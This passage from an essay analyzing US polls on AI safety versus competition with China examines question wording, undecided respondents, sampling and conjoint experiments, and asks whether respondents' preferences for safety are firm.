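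Whether a question offers a "not sure" option can change the size of a majority. Three questions without that option and with a mild downside or none, two from Fox News and one from Axios and Harris, gave competition-first shares of 19%, 19% and 23%. The three similar questions at the top of the table, which let people be unsure, gave 8%, 9% and 12%. The safety-first shares were about the same in both groups, between 76% and 82%. If undecided people had divided like everyone else, as they usually do, pressing them would have raised both shares, and the safety-first share more. Instead, they seem to have mostly chosen competition. China is probably not the reason, since only one of the three questions without a "not sure" option named it. These are different surveys, so the comparison is only suggestive, but in polls where many people are unsure, the safety-first share among those who chose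 a side may overstate the majority by five or ten points.

Undecided respondents could also have changed the result in the lower half of the table. If all of them had chosen the competition-first answer, safety would still have won the top five questions easily, but it would have tied in AIPI's June 2024 poll and lost in the last three.

### The type of sample

The lead varies widely among polls of the same population, so the choice of population cannot account for the range. The lead runs from 71 points to −8 in polls of all adults, from 61 to 10 in polls of registered voters, and from 64 to 21 in polls of likely voters. Switching from adults to registered voters might change the lead by a few points, but the wording makes a far larger difference within each population.

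The effect of random versus opt-in sampling is harder to judge. Gallup and Fox News, which recruit people at random, both found leads for safety above 60 points. Pollsters with opt-in panels who asked equally mild questions did too, so opt-in panels evidently don't create the large majorities. But neither Gallup nor Fox News has asked people to accept a Chinese lead. The weakest results for safety come from RMG and Public First, and no poll with random recruitment has published the same kind of question.

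### Experiments that vary the proposal

The best evidence on how much the word "safety" affects people's choices comes from an experiment in seven countries. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults from opt-in panels in December 2025, including 2,012 Americans. Respondents compared whole proposals whose features the researchers varied at random, a method called a conjoint experiment.

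Each respondent saw two proposals for regulating AI side by side, chose one, and rated both from 1 to 7. Every proposal had three features, each with two possible values:

- Its purpose was to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation in AI.
- Either government authorities or technology firms would develop it.
- It would apply either nationally or internationally.

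Each respondent did this nine times, three times each for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Before each set, they read a short description of the benefits and risks of AI in that field. The features were assigned at random, so the proposals for safety were otherwise the same, on average, as those for innovation. If people chose the safety proposals more often, their purpose must have been the reason.

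Americans were 16.8 points more likely to choose a proposal when its purpose was safety, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points. The effect was larger in Britain (22.2) and Germany (21.0), smaller in South Africa (14.2) and Brazil (9.3), and close to zero in India and China. For Americans, the purpose mattered about six times as much as whether government or companies wrote the rules. They had no clear preference between national and international rules.

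The 16.8 points are not directly comparable with the leads in the table, because in 43% of the pairs both proposals had the same purpose, so it could not affect the choice. Only the other 57% set safety against innovation. If p is the share of people who chose safety in those pairs, then

0.57 × (2p − 1) = 0.168,

which gives p ≈ 0.65. When the purposes differed, Americans chose the safety proposal by about 65% to 35%, a lead of about 30 points.

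That is much less than the 86% share for safety in *Trump and AI*, where voters also chose between safety and innovation. Careless answers may explain some of the gap, since 43% of the Americans failed an attention check and people who answer without reading split evenly. But Lundgren and Tallberg found only slightly stronger preferences among attentive respondents. More of the gap probably comes from the proposals' other features, because who writes the rules and where they apply will sometimes lead people to choose an innovation proposal. The experiment therefore measures how often people's preference between safety and innovation determines which policy they choose, which a direct question about the two doesn't measure.

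The experiment did not mention competition with China or attach any loss to choosing safety. It came closest in the questions on warfare, where respondents read that AI could bring advantages on the battlefield. Across the seven countries, safety raised a proposal's chances by 13.7 points in the warfare questions, 12.1 in those on the workplace and 11.8 in those on policing. A general reminder of military advantage evidently did not weaken the preference for safety, but a warning that a particular rival would win might.

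Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran an experiment on competition with China in their 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults for the Center for the Governance of AI. They randomly divided respondents into four groups. Three groups each read a different message about an AI arms race between the United States and China: one nationalist, one stressing the risks of a race, and one appealing to common humanity. The fourth group read no message. All respondents then said how much they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, and that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race.

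According to GovAI, the answers to the two statements were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05, where −1 would mean that everyone who favored one opposed the other. Among respondents who read about the risks of a race, the correlation was still only −0.12. Americans in 2018 did not see competing and cooperating with China as opposites. The survey predates ChatGPT and did not ask about domestic safety rules, but its result resembles what Gallup and Quinnipiac found later, when many respondents wanted both safety and a strong position against rivals. Forced-choice questions make respondents pick one of these goals, and their answers then depend on how sharply the pollster sets the two against each other.

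### Do people mean it?

Skeptics object that most people have thought little about AI. A respondent who chooses safety rules "even if" development slows gives up nothing by saying so, and may never have considered what slower development would mean for wages, medicine or defense.

There is good evidence that people answer survey questions on subjects they know nothing about. Schuman and Presser asked about the Agricultural Trade Act of 1978, a law that hardly anyone can have heard of. About 30% gave an opinion, but only about 10% did when interviewers offered the option of having no opinion. Opinions on AI showed similar weaknesses in 2023. AI Impacts reports that fewer than 1% of people named AI as the most important political issue, and that the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 1% in one survey and 15% in another. In the seven-country experiment, people chose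 whichever proposal came first 55.8% of the time. Being listed first therefore gave a proposal an 11.6-point advantage, almost as large as the advantage from having safety as its purpose (12.5 points across the seven countries).

Americans now say they know more about AI, according to Gallup, and most voters in the May 2026 Fox News poll called it urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara 2026). But people readily call an issue urgent when a pollster asks only about that issue. The parties have also given them little guidance so far. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the Annenberg Public Policy Center, notes how little the parties disagree on AI and says the public is "waiting to see what politicians will do". Opinions could therefore shift quickly if party leaders took clear and opposite sides.

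The main reply is that safety led in nine of the ten questions in the table, which eight different pollsters or sponsors asked over more than three years. People with no opinion at all would answer more or less at random, so results would fall near an even split and shift from one poll to the next. They would not favor safety by three or four to one whenever the downside of choosing it is mild.

The seven-country experiment supports this reply. Lundgren and Tallberg tested knowledge with three easy questions, such as which of four companies develops AI. The 23% who got all three right preferred safety about as strongly as everyone else. If the preference came from ignorance, it should have been weaker among them. But the effect of safety was 8.5 points smaller among people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs than among people with none of these advantages.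 That could mean that people become less cautious when they think more about the downsides of putting safety first, or that people who expect to gain from AI mind its risks less.

The University of Maryland poll is a stronger test, because respondents had read arguments against pre-testing before 79% of them favored it.

Americans lean toward caution across different pollsters, wordings and levels of knowledge, so their preference is real. This consistency does not rule out that the preference would weaken if the downside of caution became vivid, because most of the questions that produced large majorities described a mild downside or none. When America's New Majority Project asked voters to think about China between two identical questions, the lead for limits fell by 30 points within a few minutes, so the preference is not firm.

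The objection that respondents only imagine the consequences of their choice applies to both answers. Someone who chooses to beat China "even if" it means fewer safeguards doesn't suffer the effects of a bioweapon or a failed power grid while answering. If only imagining the consequences makes the safety-first answer unreliable, the competition-first answer is just as unreliable, and the narrow win for speed in Public First's 2024 poll is no better a guide to what people would accept than Gallup's 80% for rules.

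### Harder questions in September 2026

In Politico's September 2026 poll, Americans favored a pause by only 17 points and were split on whether to fall behind to reduce the risk. Compared with Gallup's 80% to 9%, these results could look like a sign that the public was turning against safety.

Opinion is unlikely to have moved against safety, because other polls from that month found large majorities for it. On 15 and 16 September, as Politico was finishing its interviews, respondents to *Trump and AI* chose safety over innovation by 76% to 12%. Two weeks later, the Quinnipiac University Poll reported that 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development, and that 73% were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival.

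Older polls on a pause are the best comparison for Politico's 48% to 31%. In 2023, 49% supported pausing AI research in AIPI's survey and 51% in Rethink Priorities' survey, with 25% opposed in both. Support was still about half in 2026, but opposition was 6 points higher, which may be more than chance would produce. However, Politico gave the potential benefits of more powerful models as a reason to continue, and offered continuing as a position of its own. People who dislike simply opposing a safety measure may find it easier to choose progress.

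The split over falling behind China is even harder to explain as a change of opinion, because the same respondents had favored a pause in the same interview.

Opinion may still have shifted by a smaller amount. Company leaders' warnings may have pushed some people toward safety in September while Trump's opposition to a slowdown pushed others away from it, leaving the totals unchanged. The closest earlier question to Politico's came from the same polling firm, Public First, in May 2024, when responsible development lost to staying at the frontier by 8 points. An even split two years later would be a slight move toward safety, although the milder wording, "potentially fall behind" rather than letting China take the lead, could also explain the difference.
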